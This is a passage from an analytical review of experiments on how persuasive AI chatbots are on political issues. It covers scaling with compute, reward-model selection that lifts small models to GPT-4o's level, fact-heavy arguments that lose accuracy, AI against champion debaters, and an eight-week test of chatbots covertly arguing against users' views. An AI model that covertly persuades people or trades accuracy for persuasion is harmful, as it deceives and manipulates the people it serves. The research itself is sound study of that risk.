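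The result was less clear for models post-trained by their own developers. Their slope was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Because that interval contains both zero and 1.59, it is by itself weak evidence that scale had stopped mattering. But the slope was significantly lower than the one for the uniformly trained models. Either scale adds less among the most capable models, or differences in post-training obscure its effect.

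Some of the individual results favour post-training as the explanation. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.76 points. By the study's estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 5 times as much compute and xAI's Grok-3 about 12 times as much, but they moved people by only 10.51 and 9.05 points. In a direct comparison, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points less persuasive than the March 2025 version. The team treated the two versions as equal in scale and different only in post-training, which outsiders cannot confirm because OpenAI does not publish the details.

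The researchers pointed out that 3.50 points is more than the 3.19 points their curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. But 3.50 is within the range implied by the interval around the slope, which is 2.1 to 4.3 points for a hundredfold increase. It is clearly more than the gain from a *tenfold* increase, which is striking for an intervention that didn't change the model's scale.

### Comparing the two slopes

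The *PNAS* slope of 2.9 points looks almost twice as steep as 1.59, but it is the gain from ten times the parameters, not ten times the compute. For the open-weight models in the *Science* study, the compute figures follow a simple formula:

compute = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the parameter count and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. If a developer trains a model ten times larger on the same text, compute rises tenfold. If the developer also uses ten times as much text, compute rises a hundredfold, and a gain of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters becomes 1.45 per tenfold increase in compute. Llama3-8B has only a billion more parameters than Qwen1.5-7B, but Meta trained it on almost four times as much text, so training took more than four times the compute.

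Comparing the smallest and largest of the uniformly trained models gives a rough conversion from compute to parameters. The largest has about 800 times as many parameters as the smallest and used about 5,000 times as much compute. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute, the total gain is about 6.8 points, or 2.3 points per tenfold increase in *parameters*. That is a little below the *PNAS* estimate of 2.9 and well inside its interval of 1.5 to 4.3.

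Even after this conversion, the two slopes can't be reliably ranked, because the experiments used different countries and issues. The *PNAS* sample also included several models with fewer than 500 million parameters, while the *Science* study had none that small. Those models probably made the *PNAS* line steeper.

In their discussion, the *Science* researchers suggested that conversation "could enjoy greater returns to scale than static messages". The slopes give this little support, since the one for conversation is no steeper after conversion. Two other results in the same study fit the suggestion better. Some participants read a static message of 200 words instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved them by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it added another 2.94. GPT-4.5's message moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.60. (The team reported these advantages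 as 41% and 52%. The second matches the points given, but 2.94 on top of 6.1 is 48%.)

So conversation added slightly more for the larger model. But the comparison covers only two models, the team tested them in separate studies, and OpenAI had post-trained them differently. A proper test would have a range of models with the same post-training each write messages and hold conversations on the same issues.

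### Making a small model as persuasive as GPT-4o

The *Science* team tried two ways of training models to persuade. One was to train a model further on dialogues drawn from the 9,000 most persuasive in the first of the three studies, to imitate them. This added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

The second method worked much better. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which is a model that scores outputs. It predicted how much each reply would change a person's mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

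This raised the persuasive effect of two open-weight models by an average of 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. According to the preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the effect of the smaller model, an 8B model, rose from about 6 points to about 9. This matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had used roughly 50 times as much compute.

The gain makes sense because messages from a single model varied a lot in the *PNAS* experiment. Picking the best of 12 replies should help less if the replies are similar, and the team suggested this might be why the method added only 0.63 points for models that their developers had already post-trained.

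The researchers concluded that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That is plausible, but the 8B model reached 9 points only with a reward model built from GPT-4o, which its replies went through, and the training data came from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone copying the method would need a substitute for both.

Personalisation mattered much less. Giving models information about the person they were talking to, or training them on such information, added 0.43 points on average.

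### More facts, less accuracy

The team gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The most effective instruction, to focus on facts and evidence, produced an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two better-known techniques did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing personal experiences.

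The researchers then used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the study's conditions.

This weakens one step of the ceiling argument. Task completion scores stop at 3, but a frontier model that already writes on the right topic and the right side could still become more persuasive by adding more facts. Static messages leave less room for this, because 200 words can hold only so many claims.

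As with task completion, the link between the number of claims and persuasion may not be causal. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence might also make a model's arguments clearer or better organised.

This kind of persuasion reduced accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate, but accuracy for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised information. The team also combined the most effective model, instruction and training methods, and estimated that such a system would move people by 15.9 points on average and make 22.5 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. That effect is above the *PNAS* paper's ceiling of about 12 points, which did not apply to models trained to persuade.

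The persuasion does not seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that tries to produce many facts runs out of good ones.

### AI against champion debaters

In the *PNAS* experiment, no model was significantly more persuasive than ten human-written messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, is strong evidence against a limit near the human level in conversation. Its four experiments together covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

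The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for persuading people. The study also recruited 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
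|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of the debaters tried again after about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The researchers then limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. Debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

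So AI seems to have beaten the debaters by saying more in the time available, since it was about as persuasive as they were per word. This fits fairly well with the *PNAS* result, where models and people wrote about equally persuasive 200-word messages, because a fixed length removes most of the advantage of writing quickly. AI's lead in conversation is therefore not evidence that newer models would write much better static messages.

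Some evidence counts against the explanation based on quantity. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, had an AI keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. This halved their length and cut the number of claims by about a third, but did not detectably weaken the effect. Telling the AI to avoid facts reduced the effect to 3.81 points, compared with 11.62 for an AI that gave facts without trying to persuade. Perhaps additional facts add little once people have enough relevant ones. The debating study also limited its AI more harshly, removing two thirds of the claims and making people wait for each reply.

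The human benchmark also depends on what the humans are doing. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds and found no evidence that the chatbots were more persuasive. A campaign choosing between a chatbot and an advert would care more about that comparison than about how debaters perform in a text chat.

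Most of the effect also wore off. In a September 2026 follow-up with the debating study's participants, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

### Persuading people who did not ask for it

All of these experiments paid people for their attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third also had an unmodified chatbot, but at the end they had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

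Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. If answers varied as much as they did in the *PNAS* experiment, 0.36 standard deviations would be about 11 points on a 0 to 100 scale, similar to the effects in the other conversation experiments. The technology evidently persuaded these participants when they argued with it directly.

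Kalla concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The result is good evidence that covert persuasion of this kind does little, but the reason is less clear. The chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and most people probably do not discuss economic policy with a chatbot often. A covert campaign might do better on a subject that people raise every day, or if it steered conversations towards its subject.

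Such conversations can be hard to start. In the 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted with chatbots replied, according to the campaign's figures in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, cited by Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* If each voter who replied had moved by 13 points, about the effect in the debating study, the average shift among everyone the campaign texted would have been about 0.2 points.

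Tadepalli also argued that Republicans, who paid for about 90% of the AI-generated adverts, did worse than the polls had predicted. This is much weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and an AI-generated advert is not a conversation.

The *Science* researchers themselves called engagement a critical bottleneck, so there is little disagreement that it matters, only about how long it will remain a bottleneck. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and a company that controlled a popular chatbot would not need to text people to reach them. Kalla's experiment suggests that even such a company would struggle to change minds without being obvious about it.

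### Static messages since 2025

If attention is the main limit, short messages matter more than their smaller effects suggest. In the *Science* study, conversation was about one and a half times as persuasive as a static message. A campaign could make up that difference by getting about one and a half times as many people to read the message, which is probably easier than getting people to talk to a chatbot for nine minutes.

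Nobody appears to have published a 2026 experiment comparing static messages from models of different sizes or generations, so the *PNAS* curve has no direct update. Two 2026 studies come close. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* had people read texts on ten political issues, but it compared stages of training instead of model sizes. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compared newer models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but it tested them in conversation instead of with static messages.

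The closest evidence still comes from static messages in the *Science* study, where GPT-4.5 had an effect of 6.9 points and GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1. GPT-4.5 used an estimated five times as much compute, so the 0.8-point gap would fit a slope of about 1 point per tenfold increase in compute, lower than the slope for conversation. But with only two models, tested in separate studies, the gap could just as easily be due to post-training or chance.
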